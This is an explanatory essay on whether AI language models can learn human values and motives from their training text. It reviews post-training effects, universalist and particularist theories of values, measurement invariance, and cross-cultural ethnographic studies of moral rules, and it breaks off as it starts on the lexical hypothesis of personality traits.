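# Whether human values and motives can be recovered from the text that trains AI systems

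## What it means to recover values and motives from text

A language model is a program that learns to predict text and can then write text and answer questions. People wrote most of the text it learns from, and in it they praise, forbid, complain, pray, bargain and make excuses. A model that predicts such text well has learned a good deal about what people care about. Researchers disagree about whether these concerns are those of human beings in general or of the cultures and periods that most of the text comes from. If all societies share the main human values, a large sample of text from almost anywhere will contain them; otherwise, the values an AI system can learn from text depend on which text is chosen.

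Much of the technical literature does not address the question. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 research papers on aligning AI systems with human values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not name a particular group of people whose values the system should follow. The first figure is rough, since the annotators agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values.

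### From text to model

Training begins with pretraining. The program receives a passage, predicts the next word or piece of a word, compares its prediction with what the writer wrote, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the right word more likely next time. It repeats this over a very large body of text. Values are not an explicit part of the procedure, but learning something about what grandmothers forgive helps the program predict how a sentence that begins "My grandmother would never forgive me if I" continues. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and is not yet much use as an assistant.

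Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in the two steps described in *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to a set of instructions. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one to the other. Some methods first train a separate reward model to score answers as the judges would, then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Others train the assistant directly on the pairs.

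The effects of pretraining and post-training are hard to tell apart in a finished assistant. Bhatia and colleagues followed models through post-training and asked them 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration and abortion. They trained the same small Llama 3 model on two popular sets of examples. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, that probability hardly changed, and the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, the chatbot in WildChat, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, a researcher who used the WildChat model's answers to infer opinion in the pretraining text would have mistaken GPT-3.5's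 habit for that opinion.

Post-training can also exaggerate whatever imbalance its examples contain. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took American survey questions on which two groups' majorities disagree, for instance Democrats and Republicans. They built eleven sets of training examples in which the first group's answers made up a proportion *p* of the whole, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then counted how many of the trained model's answers matched each group's majority (*n*₁ and *n*₂) and computed

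$$\mathrm{Agr}(p)=\frac{n_1(p)}{n_1(p)+n_2(p)}$$

A model that reproduced the mixture would score *p*. On questions that the training examples covered, all three base models scored further from one half than *p*, whichever training method was used. The preference also carried over, more weakly, to questions the examples did not cover. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores returned close to *p*. The design is artificial because every training example concerns a disputed opinion, while few do in an ordinary post-training set. Still, the results give a reason not to infer from an assistant's lopsided answers that its training text came from an equally lopsided population of writers.

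Post-training pushes different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions. After post-training, Llama was more likely to let a person's own preference override a cultural norm, and Qwen was slightly more likely to, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to follow the norm.

Correcting for post-training is harder because post-training is not independent of pretraining. Developers build reward models, which score an assistant's responses during post-training, out of language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian et al., 2026) found that these scores reflect the base model's leanings. Reward models built on Llama favoured words of agency (achievement, assertion), and those built on Google's Gemma favoured words of communion (warmth, belonging), even when the preference data and training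 procedure were identical. Pretraining therefore influences an assistant through both its own base model and the reward model used to train it. Cleaner evidence about what text teaches comes from base models, or from comparing a base model with its post-trained version.

### Values, motives and three senses of recovery

Here, a value is a general goal or standard that a person considers important, such as security or fairness. A motive is what actually moves a person to act, whether or not they would state it. The two can differ. The anthropologist Donald Brown gives an example in *Human universals, human nature & human culture* (2004): people in many societies ignore hunger and thirst for a time to keep the approval of those who fast alongside them. If asked why they fast, they would probably name their faith, and both explanations may be true. Text contains many explanations like faith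 and few like approval, because people more readily write down what they think is worth wanting than what drives them.

Researchers who test models often measure neither values nor motives. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, define a model's value on a topic as its probabilities of supporting, opposing or staying neutral, which is a stance. Someone may oppose immigration out of concern for security or because they believe it is unfair to low-paid workers, and their stance alone does not show which reason they have.

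"Recovering" values from text can mean three different things. The first is recovery in description, where a model can say what a person values. It may be able to say, for example, that a devout farmer would keep the holy day even with rain coming, and would rather lose part of the crop than work that day. This is knowledge about people, and an atheist ethnographer can have all of it without sharing the farmer's faith.

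Recovery in structure concerns a model's internal representations. A model represents a word or idea as a long list of numbers, and researchers can measure how close two lists are. If the list for piety is near the one for tradition and far from the one for pleasure, and people's own values show the same pattern of neighbours and opposites, the model's representations have the structure of human values. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for this kind of structure in 14 models. It uses moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgment rests on five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers found a separate direction for each concern in base models, which have had no post-training, and found that post-training changed some of these directions but not others. The structure therefore originates in pretraining, but the result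 doesn't show whether the models learned it from ordinary moral talk or from web pages about the theory.

Recovery in action is the most demanding of the three senses, and neither of the other two implies it. Suppose someone asks the model to plan the farmer's harvest week without mentioning religion, and it leaves the holy day free even though this means less grain. If it also puts piety first in other tasks where doing so requires a sacrifice, the model acts piously. Most of the post-training experiments above measured what a model answers when asked for its position. That is at most a small part of recovery in action, just as a person's answer to a pollster is a small part of their conduct.

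### The universalist account

Universalists hold that the main human values or motives, or at least their structure, are the same in all societies. Brown defines human universals as features of culture, society, language, behaviour and mind that, so far as the record goes, occur among all peoples known to ethnography and history. Much of his list *Human Universals*, as reprinted in 2002, consists of capacities and practices. Its entries include abstraction in speech and thought, affection, attachment and beliefs about death. The items closest to values and motives are ones he picks out in his essay, including empathy, reciprocity, revenge, property and the preference for one's own group.

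Brown's claim is more careful than a list of universals suggests. Some of his universals are conditional. For example, if a culture prefers one hand, it prefers the right. Others are what he calls universal pools, limited sets of options from which each society selects. A few contrasts, such as sex and generation, are enough to build the kinship terms of nearly every language. If values formed a universal pool, societies would still look quite different from one another, but nothing in the pool would be wholly foreign to any of them.

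Evolutionary psychologists give a reason to expect human universals. In *Evolutionary Psychology and Conceptual Integration*, Cosmides, Tooby and Barkow (1992) argue that the universals lie in the mind's evolved mechanisms, not in cultural behaviour. Natural selection built these mechanisms over about two million years of hunting and gathering, to solve recurring problems such as finding mates, raising children and cooperating. Farming and cities have existed for less than 1% as long, which is too little time for selection to build complex new mechanisms.

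In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides argue from genetics that complex adaptations must be almost universal in a species, even though every person is genetically unique. A complex adaptation needs many genes working together, and sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. If only some people had the genes for a complex mechanism, shuffling would break up the set, and hardly anyone would inherit all of it. On this argument, people can differ in temperament, but one population cannot have a motivational system that another lacks.

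Unusual customs do not refute the idea of a shared human nature. Brown explains that evolved mechanisms push people toward a few goals that they can reach by endlessly many means, that some mechanisms adjust to local conditions, and that local conditions decide the compromise when two mechanisms conflict. Observers see the means and have to infer the goals. This flexibility is also the account's weakness. If any custom is compatible with a shared human nature, the diversity of customs can't be evidence for it unless universalists state in advance which mechanisms should produce which values under which conditions. Brown also grants that most claims of universality rest on samples that were not rigorously drawn.

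### The particularist account

Particularists hold that particular cultures form values and motives, which cannot be understood apart from those cultures. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz defends this view in *The Impact of the Concept of Culture on the Concept of Man*. He argues that a proposed universal must have real content, be tied to a specific biological, psychological or social process, and matter more to a definition of humanity than cultural particularities do. He thinks the usual candidates fail all three tests. "Religion", for example, is universal only if one defines it so loosely that it covers both Aztec priests cutting out hearts and Zuñi dancers asking for rain, which leaves the word with almost no meaning. He also objects to a proposed universal value. Zuñi culture prizes restraint, while Kwakiutl culture encourages display, and Geertz accuses the anthropologist Clyde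 Kluckhohn of evasion for reconciling them by saying that both peoples prize the norms of their own culture.

His positive argument also comes from evolution. Toolmaking and hunting began among small-brained ancestors well over a million years before modern humans appeared, so most of the brain's growth took place in creatures that already lived partly by culture, and the resulting brain depends on culture. He argues that people inherit very general capacities, too loose to guide action until a culture fills them in. People are "incomplete or unfinished animals who complete or finish ourselves through culture", and always through a specific culture, such as Javanese, Hopi or Italian. A person without a culture would be helpless, and would not be an example of raw human nature. He compares people to Chartres cathedral, which is made of stone and glass but which nobody can understand from the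 properties of those materials.

The psychologist Richard Shweder gives the position a research programme. In *The Three Psychologies* (2011), he describes cultural psychology as the study of local "mentalities", the goals, values and pictures of the world that members of a group inherit. His examples of such groups include Oriya Brahmans in India and secular liberals on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Goals include motives, and values include the ends that people think worthy of preference. Shweder and Sullivan (1993), in *Cultural Psychology*, describe culture and psyche as making each other up, so removing the culture would not reveal a core psyche underneath. Under the slogan "universalism without the uniformity", Shweder still accepts that all human beings want, feel and judge things good or bad.

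The two camps agree that differences between cultures can reveal something general about people. Cosmides and colleagues treat cultural variation as data about the mechanisms beneath it. Geertz likewise says that a trait need not be common to reveal something general, and points to sickle-cell anemia, which is rare but has taught geneticists a great deal. They disagree about how much the inherited part of the mind contains. If evolution built many specialized mechanisms with definite goals, any society's writings should show signs of those goals. If it built only general capacities, values come from culture, and one society's writings are a poor guide to another's values.

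People also disagree about what is worth knowing. Shweder illustrates this with a story about two psychologists who presented experiments with the Kpelle people of Liberia. A critic replied that the Kpelle had the same thought processes as anyone else and differed only in their beliefs, values and classifications. For Shweder, these are the things worth studying. They are also what a language model is most likely to learn from text.

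### Shared structure, different priorities

A third view, between these two, is that people everywhere share a set of moral concerns but rank them differently. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021) reviews several versions. Shweder himself proposed that cultures give different weight to three ethics: autonomy (the individual's rights and needs), community (duties and standing within the group) and divinity (the purity of the soul). Residents of the temple town of Bhubaneswar judged it morally wrong for a widow to eat fish, although it harmed no one; an American would more likely call it her own business. Moral foundations theorists compare their five concerns to the sliders of an equalizer, set at different levels in each society. In one comparison cited in the review, participants from South, East and Southeast Asia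 scored higher on loyalty and purity than participants from North America, Britain and Western Europe.

One worry about this view is that a questionnaire with five scales will produce five scores for anyone who fills it in. Another is that the people who have filled it in so far may not be representative. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, 2010) argues, in Shweder's summary, that most research in mainstream psychology has drawn on people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, typically college students, and that their results are anomalous compared with the rest of the world. Brown, a universalist, makes a similar complaint, and notes that even susceptibility to certain optical illusions turned out to vary between cultures.

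The WEIRD argument is about what can be inferred from an unusual sample. It does not by itself favour particularism, because such a sample can hide a universal as easily as it can suggest a false one. The argument applies to language models in two ways, because WEIRD societies supplied much of the training text and most of the theories and tests that researchers use to examine the models.

### When two societies' scores can be compared

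Psychologists have a technical condition for such comparisons, called measurement invariance: a test must measure the same thing in the same way in each group. A simple model of a person's answer *x* to one question is

$$x=\tau+\lambda\eta+\varepsilon$$

where *η* is how strongly the person really holds the value, *λ* (the loading) is how much the answer rises when the value does, *τ* (the intercept) is the answer's starting level, and *ε* is noise.

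Invariance has three levels, each including the one before. Configural invariance requires the same structure, meaning that the same sets of questions measure the same values in both groups. Metric invariance adds equal loadings (*λ*), so a given rise in the value moves the answer equally far in both groups, and researchers may compare how values relate to one another. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts (*τ*), so two people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answer on average, whichever group they belong to. Researchers need scalar invariance before they can treat a difference between the groups' average scores as a difference in the value.

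In two invented societies, A and B, members rate three values on a scale from 1 to 6. Benevolence is care for people close to oneself, universalism is care for all people and for nature, and power is status and control over others. The names come from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

| | Benevolence | Universalism | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in A | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Average in B | 4 | 3 | 4 |

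Societies A and B have different priorities, since power comes last in A and ties for first in B. But they share a structure, because in both societies people who rate benevolence higher rate power lower. In A, one person rates benevolence 6 and power 1, and another rates them 4 and 3. In B, one person rates them 5 and 3, and another rates them 3 and 5.

The two halves of that statement need different levels of invariance. Suppose people in B think it boastful to give oneself high marks for kindness, and all of them answer the benevolence question one point lower than they otherwise would. Their average of 4 would then have been a 5, and the gap between A and B in benevolence disappears. The relation between benevolence and power stays the same, because taking a point off everyone's answer leaves their order unchanged. Structure is therefore easier to establish across societies than priorities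 are. The same caution applies when someone gives a model a questionnaire written for people. An assistant that learned in post-training to approve of nearly everything has a different baseline (its intercept), so its average scores can't be compared directly with people's.

The example also suggests what happens when a model is trained on more text from one society than the other. If nine in ten texts come from A, and the model's ratings are an average of those in the texts, it will rate benevolence at 4.9, universalism at 4.8 and power at 2.2. It will have the structure that both societies share and almost exactly the priorities of A.

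### What should happen when the text changes

The accounts make different predictions about models that learn from different text: text in another language, from another country, or from another century.

| Account | What should stay the same | What should change | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalist | The main values and motives, and their structure | Customs and other means to the same ends | Values or motives in one body of text with no counterpart in another |
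| Intermediate | The structure | The order of priority | Values that go together in one society and conflict in another |
| Particularist | Only general capacities, such as judging things good or bad | The values themselves, their meaning and their relations | The same detailed structure in text from societies with little contact |

A change of century is the hardest test for a universalist. If, as Cosmides and colleagues argue, the evolved mechanisms cannot have changed appreciably since farming began, a shift in values over a few generations must come entirely from changed conditions acting on the same mechanisms. A change of language is less informative than it seems, because it usually brings a change of country. Comparing text in one language from two countries, such as Spanish from Spain and from Mexico, does more to separate the effects of language and country.

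Finding the same values in two bodies of text does not prove that the values are universal, since societies borrow from each other. Brown himself lists the spread of ancient and useful traits as one cause of universals. Paris had inherited the Greek stories, and the French dramatist Racine rewrote them for Parisians. Geertz recalls that when Racine's audiences wept at the same things that had moved the Greeks, Racine thought this showed that Paris and Athens had the same taste. A model trained on French and a model trained on English would likewise agree about many things because of shared inheritance and borrowing.

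### How text can mislead

Some people write far more than others. Our devout farmer may have left no writing at all, and if he appears in the training text, it may be in a novel, a missionary's letter or a comedian's joke. A model can then recover, in great detail, only how an outsider portrayed him. Scholarly writing is also slanted. Brown points out that anthropologists have focused far more on the differences between societies than on what they have in common, so a model that learned about distant peoples from ethnographies may exaggerate how strange they are.

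Much of life also goes unwritten because everyone takes it for granted. Anthropologists distinguish "emic" features, which a people represent in their own concepts, from "etic" ones, which are present whether or not anybody there has a concept for them. Every people has grammar, for example, though some have no concept of it. Brown suspects that emic universals are much rarer than etic ones. If so, the values and motives that people share most widely may be among the least discussed, and people will write most about where they disagree or fall short. Even an unstated motive can show in what people keep writing about. Brown mentions the millions of songs, poems and stories about attraction between men and women, and asks what could explain them other than the mind's preoccupation with the topic.

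The last difficulty is that the training text contains the theories under test, a problem that doesn't arise on anything like this scale in work with human subjects. The web holds Schwartz's papers, the questionnaires that go with them, lecture notes on moral foundations and Brown's list. When a model places piety near tradition, it may have learned the association from the words of thousands of believers or from a psychology textbook. To avoid this, a researcher can look for values that no published theory covers, or train a model only on text older than the theory.

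## Moral rules in ethnographies of 256 societies

Researchers can check whether text from many societies contains the same values by searching the text itself, without a language model. The most direct attempt used ethnographies, descriptions of a people usually written by someone who has lived among them. For *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse read passages about 60 societies. For *Moral universals* (2024), Alfano, Cheong and Curry used a word-counting program to extend the search to 256 societies. Both teams tested the same theory and found support for a short list of universal moral rules.

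### Seven problems of cooperation

The theory, morality-as-cooperation, holds that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation in human social life. It draws on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. In a non-zero-sum game, one party's gain need not be another's loss, and everyone can come out ahead, but only if they act together or limit their conflict. Some solutions evolved as instincts, and people invented others, such as contracts and courts. The theory predicts that people in every society will call the behaviour that solves each problem morally good.

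| Problem | Behaviour that solves it | Moral rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives share genes, so genes for helping relatives can spread | Caring for children, helping kin, avoiding incest | Family values |
| People gain by acting together but must settle on the same plan | Forming alliances, following local conventions | Group loyalty |
| A partner can take a benefit and give nothing back | Returning favours, paying debts, taking revenge | Reciprocity |
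| Rivals would both suffer from a fight, and one is stronger | Displaying strength and courage | Bravery |
| Rivals would both suffer from a fight, and one is weaker | Deferring to the stronger or senior party | Respect |
| Several people want something that they can divide | Splitting it, bargaining, taking turns | Fairness |
| Several people want something that one of them already holds | Leaving it with the holder | Property rights |

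The theory counts bravery and deference as cooperation because they can settle a conflict without a fight. Two men who want the same field could fight until one is crippled. If they instead display their bravery and size each other up, the weaker man can defer and both avoid the fight.

The theory holds that moral rules are universal but that societies can rank them differently. It predicts that a society will give most weight to the rules for the problems it faces most often. People who deal mainly with relatives and elders would care more about family and respect, while people who trade with strangers of equal standing would care more about fairness. The theory is therefore close to the intermediate view between universalism and particularism.

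### Hand-coding 60 societies

The passages came from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of thousands of ethnographies in which anthropologists have indexed each paragraph by subject. Curry and colleagues used the archive's standard sample of 60 societies, chosen at random within six world regions to limit the number with a shared history. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of description and had been studied by at least one trained ethnographer who stayed for more than a year and had a working knowledge of the language. The team took every paragraph indexed under "Ethics" or "Norms" and searched the rest using keywords and related headings, such as "Mutual Aid". They collected 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources dating from 1704 to 2009.

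Two of the researchers read all the paragraphs and recorded whether each one presented each of the seven behaviours as morally good, morally bad, or neither. They found relevant material in 1,426 paragraphs, and a third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, coded these again. The two sets of codes matched in 87% of decisions. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.58. The readers sometimes disagreed about whether a paragraph expressed approval, but none of them coded approval where another coded condemnation. They then discussed their differences until they agreed on every paragraph.

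Moral judgments of the behaviours appeared in 761 paragraphs. There were 962 judgments, and all but one were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated by others. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk record approval of respect for property, so Curry and colleagues treat the case as a display of dominance outweighing property rights. They also found 18 cases of conflict between two of the rules, half of them between family and group.

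None of the 60 societies slights and condemns any of these seven rules. This is good evidence against John Locke's claim in 1690 that almost every rule of virtue is slighted and condemned by some whole society.

The evidence that each society holds each rule is much weaker. Respect for property appeared in 90% of societies and fairness in only 15%, and the average society showed 4.4 of the seven rules. Curry and colleagues attribute many of the gaps to missing records, since ethnographers wrote down moral opinions more or less by chance. The number of rules found in a society did rise with the number of paragraphs about it (a correlation of 0.43). The rules were about equally common in all six regions, but with roughly ten societies per region, the comparison could have detected only a large difference.

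The definitions of the categories also affected the percentages. Dividing something counted as fairness only if people would otherwise have fought over it. The third reader at first included ordinary sharing, and marked fairness in 148 paragraphs where the other two had not. Under that wider definition, fairness would have looked far more common. Property was defined broadly, with a single category for every kind of ownership. Curry and colleagues noticed that societies varied considerably in who could own what, including whether people could own one another. If they had divided property into narrower rules, each would have appeared in fewer societies.

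### Counting words in 256 societies

Hand-coding is slow, so Alfano and colleagues built a dictionary that a computer could apply to the whole archive. They listed words and phrases for people who keep or break each rule, and five colleagues who knew the theory added more. They left out ambiguous words such as "own", which can refer to property but also occurs in "her own family". The final dictionary had 371 entries for virtues and 148 for vices.

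They then used WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, to find related terms. The search produced thousands of candidates, many of them useless. Searching from "member", for example, turned up words for male genitalia. Two of the researchers judged the relevance of more than 4,000 candidates, and the team agreed on the final lists through discussion. The finished dictionary has 14 lists, one of virtues and one of vices for each rule. Some entries, such as "supermom", "helicopter parent" and "carjack", plainly come from the researchers' own society.

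The program calculates the percentage of a paragraph's words that are on a list. Suppose an ethnographer writes a paragraph of 200 words about how a village chooses the keeper of its boats. "Clan", a word on the family list, occurs four times, and "ownership", on the property list, occurs once. If no other word is on any list, the scores are

$$\text{family}=\frac{4}{200}=2\%\qquad\text{property}=\frac{1}{200}=0.5\%$$

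and zero for the other five rules. The average paragraph in the archive's "Ethics" category scores 0.92% for family, so this one seems rich in family values. But suppose one of its sentences is "A man who gives the job to his clan has done well." If the ethnographer had written "has done badly" instead, the score would still be 2%. It would also be 2% if the sentence were "The clan nearest the beach usually supplies the keeper", which reports no moral judgment at all.

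Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the program can't tell approval from condemnation, and mention the passage in Matthew's gospel where Jesus says he has come to set a man at variance with his father. They think the problem is probably minor, because 99.9% of the judgments in the hand-coded study were favourable. That is a fair answer about condemnation, but it doesn't address paragraphs that merely mention a clan, because the figure covers only passages in which readers had already found a moral judgment.

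To validate the dictionary, Alfano and colleagues tested whether its scores predicted human readers' codes for the 2,436 "Ethics" paragraphs about the original 60 societies. Each of the dictionary's word lists predicted its own category better than any other list did. An increase of one standard deviation in a paragraph's family score multiplied the odds that readers had coded it for family by 1.82. For fairness, the figure was 4.43. When the researchers converted these predictions to yes or no, about 80% were correct.

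The dictionary model's 80% accuracy on family values is poor because the readers found those values in only 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs. A program that always answered "no" would have been right 94% of the time. The model identified 110 of the 138 paragraphs, but it also flagged 469 where the readers had found none, so fewer than one in five of its positive answers were correct. The model's kappa ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family.

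Alfano and colleagues then used the model to predict the share of societies in which each rule appears. The program read 9,653 paragraphs, about 1.6 million words, on 256 societies. Another 75 societies in the archive had no paragraphs under "Ethics".

| Rule | Hand-coded, 60 societies | Predicted, same 60 | Predicted, other 196 | Predicted, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% | 80% |
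| Group | 73% | 95% | 88% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% | 74% |
| Bravery | 53% | 92% | 78% | 81% |
| Respect | 58% | 92% | 81% | 84% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% | 47% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% | 78% |

The bravery figures are not strictly comparable, because the dictionary's list for that rule also includes words for generosity.

As Alfano and colleagues say, most of the predictions are too high. Errors in single paragraphs accumulate across a society. The model wrongly flagged about one in five of the paragraphs without family values. If one flagged paragraph is enough to credit a society with a rule, and the errors are independent, a society with ten such paragraphs has about a 90% chance of being wrongly credited with family values. The predicted shares therefore depend heavily on how much ethnographers wrote about each society.

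Alfano and colleagues argue that the comparison still works. The word scores of the 196 new societies hardly differ from those of the original 60, so the model's errors are probably similar in both groups, and the rules are probably about as common in both. This argument is reasonable but indirect. Hand-coding some of the 196, as they suggest, would test it. Unlike the original 60, the larger set also has no protection against counting neighbours with a shared history as separate evidence. I would put more weight on the results people got by reading about the 60 societies than on the program's results for all 256.

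The word counts are a first look at how the emphasis varies. Region accounts for at most about 6% of the variation between paragraphs, and way of subsistence for about 2%. Alfano and colleagues describe both effects as minor. Still, some averages differ widely. Words for heroism make up 0.91% of the text on European societies and 0.27% of the text on North American ones. They make up 0.78% of the text on pastoralists and 0.34% of the text on people who combine herding with farming. Family words are most common for intensive farmers (1.26%) and least common for people who live mainly by hunting and gathering (0.54%). The frequency of reciprocity words does not differ significantly between ways of subsistence.

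The effects can be small despite these gaps because most paragraphs score zero on any given list, so paragraphs from the same region differ a great deal. It is unclear whether the gaps reflect different priorities or what ethnographers went to study. Several of the European passages that Alfano and colleagues quote, for example, are about honour in Greece or feuds in Montenegro.

### Outsiders' texts and the theory's categories

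Nearly all of this evidence is outsiders' descriptions of other people's morals, mostly written in English, and writers can disagree about the same society. One ethnographer reported that the Navajo expect people to repay every debt and keep favours in balance, while another reported that they regard help as free and recognize no moral obligation to return it. A reader who had only the second account might count the Navajo as an exception to reciprocity rather than as evidence for it.

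Translation can also make societies look more alike than they are. The Kapauku of New Guinea have an expression, *uta-uta*, or "half-half", which their ethnographer said comes very close to what "we" call equity. Someone who codes that passage as fairness is relying on the ethnographer's judgment of that closeness. Applying the same code to two societies does not establish that it measures the same value in both, a problem known as measurement invariance.

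Curry and colleagues respond to the general worry about sources by arguing that the archive probably leads them to underestimate how widespread the rules are, because it wasn't collected to test their theory. This may well be true of rules that ethnographers failed to mention, but it doesn't address the possibility that ethnographers described unfamiliar rules in familiar words. Alfano and colleagues accept that the texts are second-hand, and recommend that future work use sermons, speeches, newspapers and first-person narratives, in more languages.

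The selection of passages also favoured the theory. The archive's definition of "Ethics" lists loyalty, courage and filial piety as examples of virtue, and cowardice and neglect of kinship obligations as breaches. Indexers who followed it were therefore looking for several of the seven rules before anyone tested the theory. Coders were also told to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Both choices will have raised the number of favourable judgments. However, neither would have hidden a society that despised loyalty, because an indexer would have filed that under "Ethics" too. The lack of condemnation is therefore stronger evidence than any of the percentages.

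Curry and colleagues searched for only seven categories, so they could not have found an eighth. Three of the four comments the journal printed with their paper raise versions of this problem. The psychologist Paul Bloom points to rules about sex, the treatment of corpses and hitting people, none of which seems to fit the seven categories. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban add the Indian prohibition on killing cows, and argue that many moral rules leave everyone worse off. The philosopher David Wong notes that people also moralize ideals of a worthwhile life, such as the grace with which someone performs a Confucian ritual. Bentahila and colleagues likewise object that the theory neglects disgust, the emotion behind the purity concern in moral foundations theory.

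Curry and colleagues answer that people moralize disgust only when it helps to solve a problem of cooperation, such as the risk of infection from a corpse. They suggest that sexual morality is also about cooperation, since infidelity breaks a contract and seducing someone's partner resembles theft. The cow may be sacred because people regard it as family, as a symbol of the group, as a benefactor that deserves gratitude, or as a sign of wealth. These hypotheses could be tested. But Bloom asks what would falsify the theory, and it is hard to say which taboo would count against it when it can offer four explanations for one.

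The same difficulty affects apparent counterexamples. Alfano and colleagues found Bedouin, Greek, Pashtun and Wogeo passages in which people admire theft, and interpret them as conflicts between property and bravery. That is plausible, since the passages praise the thief's daring. A conflict between values is a less plausible explanation for the !Kung of southern Africa, whose ethnographer said that they attach no value to fighting, have no ideal of honour, and admire healers instead. Nothing in that passage suggests that the !Kung value bravery in battle but value something else more.

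### What people in seven societies said

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people directly. For *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), Fessler, Barrett and colleagues interviewed 237 adults: Tsimane' and Shuar in South America, Yasawa islanders in Fiji, Karo Batak in Indonesia, Sursurunga in Melanesia, villagers in western Ukraine, and city dwellers in California. Interviewers read them seven short stories in the local language. In each, a man did something clearly harmful or unjust: he stole from a stranger, beat his wife, injured a friend who had hurt him by accident, cheated a buyer or seller, spread a false rumour, bribed a witness, or raped a woman.

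Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good", and about 95% of the ratings were "bad" or "extremely bad". The stories overlap with the theory's rules on property and reciprocity, and here the judgments come from the people themselves. Fessler and colleagues chose acts they expected people to condemn, so the agreement is unsurprising, but it extends well beyond WEIRD societies.

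To test their main prediction, Fessler and colleagues had each participant rate the act again, supposing first that a local authority had called it "not bad", then that it had happened long ago, and then that it had happened far away in another society. They predicted that participants would judge the act less harshly in these cases, contrary to an influential view in psychology that people see moral rules as binding everywhere and always, whatever an authority says. On their evolutionary account, condemning a wrongdoer benefits people mainly within the group they live in, because it protects their reputation and deters attacks, so distant wrongs should provoke a weaker response.

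In all seven societies, people judged the acts less bad if they had happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval had the same effect in four societies, and the other three showed a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant. Because people rated the same acts in each condition, a local habit of giving mild ratings can't explain the result. The scale might explain part of it, because the analysis included only acts that a participant had first rated "bad" or "extremely bad", and someone who starts at the bottom of the scale can only move up. The fixed order of the questions may also have led participants to think their answers should change.

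If the result holds, it exposes a limit in the ethnographic findings, because two societies can both be recorded as respecting property and still disagree about whose property they have to respect. The codebook that Curry and colleagues used defined respect for property partly as not stealing "from your group at least", so a society could fit the definition without condemning every theft equally. One of the Bedouin passages describes stealing an enemy's cattle as an exploit to be proud of.

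### What the rules would tell a language model

If the seven rules are universal, enough text from almost any society should express all of them, usually with approval. A language model trained on that text would learn that being someone's brother is a reason to help him, that a promise creates an obligation, and that courage is admirable. A developer could expect users anywhere to recognize these considerations, and could treat it as an error if a model called cowardice a virtue. The rules would also be a sensible first guess about the values of a people who left little text.

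These rules would be far less useful when the model has to give advice. Suppose a clinic manager asks an assistant whether to hire her cousin or a better-qualified stranger. People in two towns may all value both family and fairness, yet in one town they would call her heartless for turning the cousin away, and in the other they would call her corrupt for hiring him. The list of rules gives the assistant no way to choose. Curry and colleagues had the impression that family came before group in some of their 60 societies and after it in others, but they recorded only whether each rule was present. To measure the order, researchers have to ask people how strongly they hold each rule, as a survey of cooperative morals in 63 countries has done. Even a single tradition may not have a settled order. Wong points out that Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while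 the later Confucian Xunzi said a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

The rules also don't specify what they require in a particular society. Alfano and colleagues compare local moralities to eating utensils, which come in many kinds but serve the same purpose. A particularist could accept the comparison and reply that a guest still has to learn which utensil to use. Similarly, a model that had learned only that people respect property could not predict whether a widow inherits her husband's land.

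Finally, developers should not necessarily want an assistant to act on a universal. If people everywhere care less about wrongs done far away, a model that learns from their writing may pick up that tendency along with the rules. The model must capture the tendency to describe people correctly, but an assistant that acted on it would take a fraud less seriously because the victim lived on another continent.

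## Personality traits and unstated motives read from words

Curry, Alfano and their colleagues could find only the seven rules they had listed in advance. Psychologists have two older methods that depend less on what a writer sets out to say. In the first, they infer the structure of personality from the adjectives people apply to one another, without deciding beforehand what the main traits are. In the second, they score invented stories for motives that the writers may not know they have. Each method used to require hundreds of volunteers or long hours of hand-coding, but language models have removed most of that work.

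Personality traits are lasting tendencies in how a person behaves, thinks and feels, so they are neither values nor motives. They matter here because trait psychologists have tried for some ninety years to infer human psychology from vocabulary, and can check their results against ratings of real people.

### The lexical hypothesis

The lexical hypothesis is that people develop words for the differences between people that matter in social life. For example, if villagers care whether a neighbour returns borrowed tools, they will want words for people who do and people who don't. In 1936 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected nearly 18,000 English terms for describing people.

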